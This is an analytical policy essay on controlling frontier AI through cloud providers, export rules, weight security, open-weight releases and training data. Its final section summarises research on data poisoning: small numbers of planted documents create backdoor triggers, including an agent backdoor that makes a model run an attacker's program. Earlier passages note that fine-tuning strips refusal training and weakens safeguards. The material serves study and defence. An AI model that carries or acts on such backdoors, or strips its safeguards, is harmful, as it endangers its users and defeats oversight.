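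From the bill, a provider can work out how much computing a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second:

20,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations

This figure is a ceiling. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the customer might have done only 40% of that many operations. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The ceiling calculated from this customer's bill is right at that threshold, so the provider would have to check how busy the chips were. If the customer had rented 2,000 chips, the ceiling would be 10^25 operations, and the provider wouldn't need to check.

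It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet. They cite classifiers, trained on technical data from more than 3,000 jobs, that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Real customers' jobs would vary more, and even a 5% error rate might be too high. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 other jobs.

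Cloud providers can easily suspend an account. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some storage and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead.

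### From customer checks to four roles

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts know-your-customer rules from banking. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would also need staff who could run the scheme, and other countries willing to adopt it.

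Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against expert attackers with state backing |
| Record keeper | Keeps usage records for regulators and investigators | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and whether its use matches what it declared | Likely feasible for identity, total compute and large training runs, but not for training data or safety tests |
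| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not for a particular model |

Under such a scheme, a developer that wanted enough chips for a very large training run would first have to show the provider that it had notified the government. The provider would then compare the declaration with how the developer actually used the chips. This would give regulators an independent check on developers, who otherwise report on themselves.

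A developer could try to avoid the check by training for a month with each of three providers, so that each would see only a third of the total compute. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of use as well, since a cluster big enough for a frontier run is easy to notice even if the customer leaves early. Providers would also have to report in the same format so that a regulator could add up their figures.

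### Is monitoring compatible with privacy?

Companies put trade secrets on rented machines, and a government that could inspect those machines might abuse that power. Some cloud firms also compete with their customers. Google, for example, develops its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, so a rule that made Google study Anthropic's training runs closely would help one of Anthropic's rivals.

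Heim and colleagues reply that regulators can learn much from usage totals, which providers already hold, and that only a few large companies would be above the threshold. They reject giving providers direct access to code and data. For more detailed questions, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test, they suggest confidential computing, which uses the chip to verify one fact about a job without revealing the rest. Nobody had fully tested it for this purpose when they wrote.

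The reply is persuasive for a rule about who trains very large models. But providers cannot tell from totals whether a model is dangerous, and Microsoft acted on its business records only after journalists had told it what to look for. The loss of privacy also depends on how many customers a rule covers. The US government's 2024 proposal would have made providers identify every foreign customer, however small, and Heim and colleagues note that critics thought this intrusive and of little use against cyberattacks.

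### Which rules are in force

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US customer identification rule | Makes cloud firms identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, never made final |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Lets the government license remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House in January 2026, still before Congress at the end of July |
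| US Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud firms report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | Requires a licence for chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |

For a long time, American export controls did not cover rented chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

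The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud firms and their foreign resellers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The requirement to report training runs came from the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even that order did not explicitly empower the government to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that the customer might later misuse.

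The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to close the gap, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act also want to stop China from renting what it cannot buy, but their bill is much milder. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes only voluntary reports to the Commerce Department.

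BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who sends advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An operator that takes on such customers later needs one too. Existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

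The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The same run would take almost 20 years on 760 H100s. The rule therefore restricts much ordinary commercial computing as well as frontier training.

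BIS describes the rule's target as overseas data centres, so the rule appears not to cover those in the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nothing is exported. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals.

Other governments have done less about who rents compute. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, sell or use AI, but does not require cloud firms to identify customers who train large models. Britain has no such requirement either. China requires real names for online accounts, under a general law on internet use that took effect in 2017. The United Arab Emirates promised customer checks in 2025, but only as part of its agreement with Washington on one large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

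### Finding another provider

Cloud providers are substitutes, so a rule works only if it binds nearly all of those that could serve a given customer. The market research firm Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of global cloud infrastructure spending in late 2025 at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The squares of these three shares add up to 1,410, the same concentration score that Akimitsu gives for the whole market, so that score seems to leave out the smaller providers. Those providers matter a good deal to a customer whom the big three have refused. If seven providers each independently refuse a customer 90% of the time, all seven refuse only 48% of the time.

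The number of cloud providers that can fill an order depends on its size. Very few can supply 60,000 linked chips, so a government could easily contact them all. Hundreds, including specialised firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda, can rent out the eight or so chips that someone might need to fine-tune an open-weight model. Rules for cloud providers are therefore much better suited to controlling frontier training than to preventing misuse of existing models.

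Location matters too, because a government has the strongest authority over data centres on its own soil. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps the regions where large cloud firms offer AI chips. It divides the world into countries with chips suited to training, those with chips suited only to running models, and those with none. The same researchers' 2025 update covered nine large providers and found AI chips in just over 30 countries. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

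Most governments therefore cannot regulate AI training through local data centres. The United States can also reach data centres abroad, by giving orders to American cloud firms or by putting conditions on American chips. The new BIS rule puts conditions on chips, and also requires licences for those going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The United States has no comparable authority over a Chinese provider that runs Huawei chips in China.

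BIS will also struggle to detect violations. A data centre must identify each customer's ultimate owner, but a shell company in a third country can hide this. The rule adds up the compute at data centres that work as a single network, but a customer could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. This would be awkward for training, which needs fast links between chips, but much easier for running a finished model.

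A cloud provider that cheats by renting out 60,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would bring in about $260 million. A large American cloud firm might give that up to protect the rest of its business, but a small data centre with one big tenant might not. BIS threatens such operators with the loss of future chips, a serious penalty for a company that needs new ones every few years.

A cloud provider that learns on day 45 of a 90-day training run that the customer lied can stop the job and withhold the unfinished model. This is an advantage over selling chips, but it ends once the customer has downloaded the finished weights, because closing the account does not affect those copies.

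Cutting off Chinese customers also weakens safety oversight, because American firms can no longer see how much compute those customers use once they move to Chinese data centres. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could in principle let some customers stay in return for close reporting. But renting compute to a Chinese developer would still help it build a frontier model, which the rule is meant to prevent.

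Oversight by cloud providers does not restrain developers that train models in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of compute, but the company would then be reporting on itself, with no independent check. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have large investments in OpenAI or Anthropic, which gives them a reason to be lenient with those customers. A government would need its own inspectors for the companies with the most compute.

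### When the provider fails

Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a database service called DynamoDB failed in Amazon's cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia. Amazon later traced the failure to the automated system that updates the service's entry in the internet's address book. One copy of the update program was running late and replaced a new entry with an old one, which a second copy then deleted as obsolete. That left the entry blank, so other programs could not find the database. Engineers restored it in under three hours, but other Amazon services had broken down in the meantime, and full recovery took more than 14 hours.

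Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies in over 60 countries. The outage disrupted the messaging services Snapchat and Signal, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website. Amazon has data centres in London, but some of its worldwide services depend on those in Virginia. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its cloud for more than eight hours. Alaska Airlines lost its check-in system, and the Scottish Parliament had to postpone votes.

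These outages support half of the claim that the cloud is a chokepoint for strangers and a fragility for everyone else. Millions of people depended on a component they had never heard of, but the fragility was concentrated in one company. The fault was in Amazon's own systems, so Amazon could repair it centrally while most of its customers waited. After the CrowdStrike failure, by contrast, thousands of organisations had to repair their own computers.

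The other half of the claim holds for a foreign developer that needs tens of thousands of linked American chips, but much less for one that needs a few hundred. It is also unclear who counts as a stranger. Britain is an American ally, but it relies so heavily on Amazon and Microsoft that the US government could use the two firms to put pressure on it if the countries fell out.

Easier switching would reduce that dependence, and since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud firms to help customers leave. But easier switching would also help a customer who has just been refused by one provider move to another. If every major provider had to identify its large customers, honest companies could still move freely, while dishonest ones would face the same questions at the next provider. The United States could impose that duty on its own cloud firms now, for both domestic and foreign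 customers, but it would need the Chinese government's help to extend it to Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

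## Model weights before and after release

A developer that holds the only copies of a model's weights can withdraw the model, monitor its use or repair it without asking anyone. Once outsiders have copies, no company or government can do this for all of them, even if every government acts together, because nobody knows where all the copies are. A cloud provider, for example, can close a customer's account, but it cannot delete a model that the customer has already downloaded.

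### Why nobody can recall a copy

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run it. At $2 per chip per hour, renting that server costs $16 an hour. Compressing the weights to half a byte each loses some accuracy but roughly halves the number of chips needed.

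Training a model costs far more than running it, so anyone who obtains the weights avoids the larger expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

A copy of a model's weights also lacks the protections that the developer runs on its own servers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations because it is so good at hacking. The public gets Fable 5, which has more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore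 get Mythos 5's hacking ability without any classifiers.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a digital key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights, cutting them off would not have stopped them from using the models. RAND counts one clear case of a leading model's weights leaking irreversibly, and arguably a second. The models were Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

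A developer that holds the weights can still fail to use its control. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers for outside firms used Anthropic's models without the classifiers meant to catch dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have searched users' transcripts or turned the classifiers back on.

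### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
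| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

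The limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. At ten megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to leave a server, so guards have time to notice. Text answers are small enough to get through. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

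In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, but developers are well short of it. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, which it says no frontier developer can stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. An earlier commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that. These assessments are companies' own statements and outsiders' estimates, and Anthropic withheld the caveats on six of the ten controls it listed.

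Security inside a company depends on its weakest link. RAND warns that better guards do not make up for bad software, and that a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can defeat every other protection. The same is true across the industry, because a thief who wants a frontier model can steal any developer's. If four developers hold comparable weights and each has an independent 5% chance of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one loses them is 19%. If one of the four makes its own weights impossible to steal, the chance falls only to 14%.

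In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says its security recommendations will work only if the whole frontier industry follows them. It recommends SL2, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, for models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Google also allows itself weaker security if similar public models are poorly protected, because stealing Google's models would then add little danger. This exception is reasonable for one company, but if every company adopts it, each can cite the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its own.

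Theft by a state differs from publication because a foreign intelligence agency that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, so criminals won't have access to them at first. But the victim can't confirm that the agency has deleted its copies, or stop it from sharing them later.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can gain many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. When a customer distills a rival's model without permission, the model's abilities leak. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale, which can bring them within a few months of the best American models even though they have fewer chips. Many of these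 companies publish open-weight models.

Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and these make the copying model measurably better at high-risk tasks, such as hacking, biology or programming. Volume alone is hard to police because 10,000 transcripts spread over 200 accounts come to 50 each, which looks like ordinary use.

Anthropic therefore also tries to make the transcripts less useful. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. In Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the comments that the main model writes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against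 someone deliberately trying to get around them.

Even a perfect defence against distillation would protect only one company's model. A distiller whom Anthropic shuts out can use OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so preventing distillation requires every developer with a comparable model to defend it. Open-weight models can't be defended this way, because users can generate as many transcripts as they like on their own machines.

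Research methods leak even more easily than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on a technique for building better models, whereas weights are a single large file that guards can watch. Protecting that file therefore delays other developers but doesn't stop them from building models with the same abilities on their own.

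### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of that time vary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI study that found open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the gap has been about six months for several years. Six months is a reasonable working figure for general ability, though the gap on a particular task can be much wider. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 startled Silicon Valley in July 2026 by approaching the performance of the best American models.

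China's lead among open models comes from Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), and Zhipu (GLM). Mistral is the main European publisher.

A closed developer that holds back a dangerous ability can therefore expect an open model to have it about half a year later, unless open developers hold back too. Anthropic used such a period in 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. By August, the blogger who summarised Anthropic's risk report thought GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5, though he offered no measurements. If he was right, the software's defenders had less time than the usual estimate.

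### Eleven developers and the unilateralist's curse

By a rough count, six organisations publish large, capable models: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Mistral and Amazon. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also have the means to do so. A stricter definition of the frontier would shorten the list, though it will probably grow over the next year.

If each of the eleven developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes such a model is 43%. For the six current publishers alone, it is 26%. But developers make this decision for every new model. If those six each release three models a year, with the same 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is 60%. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate below 0.3% per decision.

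It is unrealistic to assume that all six companies pose equal risk, because their incentives to publish models differ. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has a commercial reason not to publish them, while DeepSeek and Mistral built their reputations on publishing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, with Mistral last. The grades cover safety practices in general and don't measure the probability that a company will release something dangerous, but they do suggest that the risk is concentrated in a few companies. If one of the six publishes everything it trains, careful testing by the other five cannot keep that company's models off the internet.

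Developers also have no shared standard for what is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too risky, and that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and open-weight models still have this training when they are released. But anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it by fine-tuning the model. Users can also undo it by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training without standard tests detecting the change.

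According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that existing methods of making safeguards resistant to tampering were still inadequate. A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, which helps explain why a little training can make that knowledge accessible again. Newer research tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, for example by filtering the training data. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have also worked on modular training, which Amodei says may be promising. With either approach, a developer would have to identify the dangerous knowledge before publication, because it couldn't correct a mistake afterward.

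Gomes points out that customers can also strip the safeguards from hosted models if the developers let them fine-tune. He concludes, correctly, that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and shut it down.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials reportedly considered barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to impose early restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

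The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Outside researchers can also find faults in an open model that its developer missed. Relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

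This last argument has some force. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two hosted models for almost three weeks. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi from a company running its own copy. Open weights protect users from a supplier's decisions, but a hidden flaw in a popular open model would expose everyone who had built on it, and each user would have to replace the model separately.

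The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that this support for distillation was the only part of the letter that surprised him.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on July 27. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States and use AI for military dominance or repression. Whether that government publishes its weights makes no difference to the danger, and its most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret.

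He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because they are hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But barring American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks. He instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

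Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, and several signatories rent out computers to run them on. Anthropic loses customers when free models improve. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they also sell mostly closed models, so a company's business model does not fully predict its position.

The main factual disagreement between the signatories and Amodei is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories discuss only cybersecurity, where both sides can use the same model to look for flaws. But defenders also have to get fixes installed, and the Slammer worm spread six months after Microsoft had published one. Amodei's example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He presents this as a worry and wants tests to settle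 it. The answer could well differ between the two fields, in which case a single policy for all open weights would be wrong for one of them.

### Should governments wait?

*Open Questions On Open Weights* advises safety advocates not to fight open weights now, because AI-assisted crime will probably discredit the practice eventually. It argues that governments dislike paying to prevent disasters and overreact after one happens. Criminals will probably cause an expensive but survivable wave of hacking first, and the government will then act. Terrorists who use biological weapons are usually incompetent, and AI should make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. The essay makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would come without a smaller disaster as a warning.

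The essay concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one. This problem is worse because a release can't be undone. A government could ban new releases after a first attack, but the model used in it would still be on thousands of computers. Waiting for a warning works only if the first one comes before anyone has published a much more dangerous model.

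In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues prefer to decide before each release how open a model should be. They want developers to publish a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. A developer might publish a weak model in full, give vetted researchers access to a stronger one and keep the strongest on its own servers. Licence terms cannot provide the same control after publication. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

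Gomes fears that restrictions will push people towards tools that nobody oversees, unless governments also offer supervised alternatives. He cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools they had been forbidden to use. But employees breaking workplace rules are little evidence of what happens when a developer withholds its weights. People who run open models on their own machines are already unmonitored, and withholding weights might move some of them to hosted services, where monitoring is possible.

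His argument is stronger for countries without advanced chips. They cannot train a frontier model, so if they also lose access to open weights, they must send their data to foreign companies or find an unofficial supply. A government that wants their cooperation would have to offer something in return, such as cheap access to a monitored service.

### Restrictions on a developer in another country

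The ban that American officials reportedly considered in July 2026 would have applied only to US companies. It could have reduced those companies' exposure to a hidden fault in a Chinese model, but it would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its next model.

The letter's signatories want the United States to build a strong open-weight industry of its own. That could make American companies less dependent on China, but it would also add to the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw. A policy can solve the problem of dependence without affecting the problem of misuse.

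Most of the other proposals also stop at the border:

| Restriction | Who must obey it | Effect on a Chinese open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on using Chinese models | American companies and contractors | Fewer American users, but it can still publish |
| US safety tests before release | Developers under American authority | None unless it needs something from the United States |
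| Chip and equipment controls | Sellers, and the governments that license them | Slower and more expensive training |
| Defences against distillation | Every company with a comparable closed model | Less help from American models |
| Chinese safety tests before release | Developers in China | Could stop a release |

Chip controls and defences against distillation slow down a developer in China, but they don't stop it from eventually having a dangerous model to publish. Only the Chinese government can order it not to publish. Amodei recognises that his testing proposal would need Beijing's support, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too.

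The eleven developers in the rough count are all in the United States, China or France, so an agreement on testing could begin with the US and Chinese governments and the EU. That is far easier than persuading eleven companies one by one. The three have no such agreement, and if they made one, each new country with a capable developer would have to join before that developer published anything dangerous.

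## Training data

Developers train general-purpose models mostly on text from the public web, which nobody can shut off. They then refine the models with examples bought from specialist companies, any of which could refuse a customer or leak the customer's secrets. Models for biology also learn from laboratory results, a few of which could help someone make a virus more dangerous. A laboratory controls those results until it publishes them, after which they are as hard to recall as an open-weight model.

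### One archive behind many models

Common Crawl is a small American non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Other groups extract the text, remove duplicates and junk, and publish cleaned data sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied every document in two popular data sets, FineWeb and DCLM, and 97% of those in a third, Dolma 3. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% used Common Crawl. Leading developers now disclose less about their data and run their own crawlers, so outsiders cannot tell how much these developers still depend on Common Crawl.

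Common Crawl is a shared dependency but not a chokepoint. If it closed, other people would still have copies of its archives, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to crawl the web. But a fault in the archives could affect many models at once.

### Can website owners close the web?

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the request. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. Within a year, owners had used these files to forbid crawling of about 5% of the text in C4, another data set made from Common Crawl, and 28% of the text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

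Site owners can block crawlers only from their own sites, and the same text often appears on several. If five sites carry an article and each independently has a 50% chance of blocking crawlers, the chance that all five block them is about 3%. Opting out also does little about copies already collected. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives still contained articles that publishers had asked it to remove.

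Many crawlers obey robots.txt, but a growing minority do not. TollBit, which charges AI firms for access to websites, reported that AI bots ignored the file in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits from concern about this, and some of those bots were fetching a page to answer a user's question rather than collecting training data.

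Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can enforce site owners' wishes by blocking crawlers. In July 2025 it began doing so by default for new customers, which makes it a single gatekeeper for many small sites. Blocking works best against crawlers that identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser, which Perplexity disputed.

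Even if every developer honored opt-outs, this would do little for safety, because most owners opt out to protect their income or copyright. A newspaper that blocks crawlers withholds careful reporting from developers who honor the block. Dangerous material stays available on any site whose owner has not opted out.

### What 250 documents can do

Anyone who can publish text on the web can try to influence the models trained on it. Planting harmful examples for this purpose is called data poisoning. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would have made large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

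In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to create a backdoor in a larger model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or 0.00016%.

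The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not show that a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product, or that 250 documents could teach a model more complicated behaviour. In another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past crawlers and filters.

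Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker would succeed at that step. They simulated adding text to other people's web pages and calculated that about 0.13% of attempts would reach a cleaned data set. Getting 250 documents in would therefore take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated tools. They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, their smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias, but a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

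In a later experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents, models that can run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and the agents were then fine-tuned on clean data. In 32 attempts at each test task, the agent with four billion weights ran the malicious command at least once on 93% of tasks, compared with 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 13% for one with 600 million. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

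That dose was 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The largest agent still ran the command occasionally when the researchers cut the dose to about 500,000 tokens. The two results on model size may differ because ordinary fine-tuning weakens a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only in a rare situation. All of these models were far smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear which trend would continue at frontier scale.

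A larger data set gives some protection against cruder attacks that try to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general quality falls as the share of corrupted text rises, so an attacker would need much more corrupted text for a larger data set.

Nobody can check the whole web for poisoned documents, but the groups that clean shared data sets can help many developers at once. If the makers of FineWeb found a reliable way to detect such documents, everyone who used the next version would benefit. They could also abuse this influence. *Position* (2026), an article on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that anyone who filters or alters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

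### Companies that sell training examples

After pre-training, developers need examples of good answers and ratings of bad ones. They buy many of these from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire people to write and judge answers. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues shows Scale AI working for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

AI companies can replace a data supplier, even one that serves four of the largest of them. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Google and OpenAI then began moving their work to other suppliers. A government that ordered one such supplier to refuse a developer would probably delay that developer only briefly.

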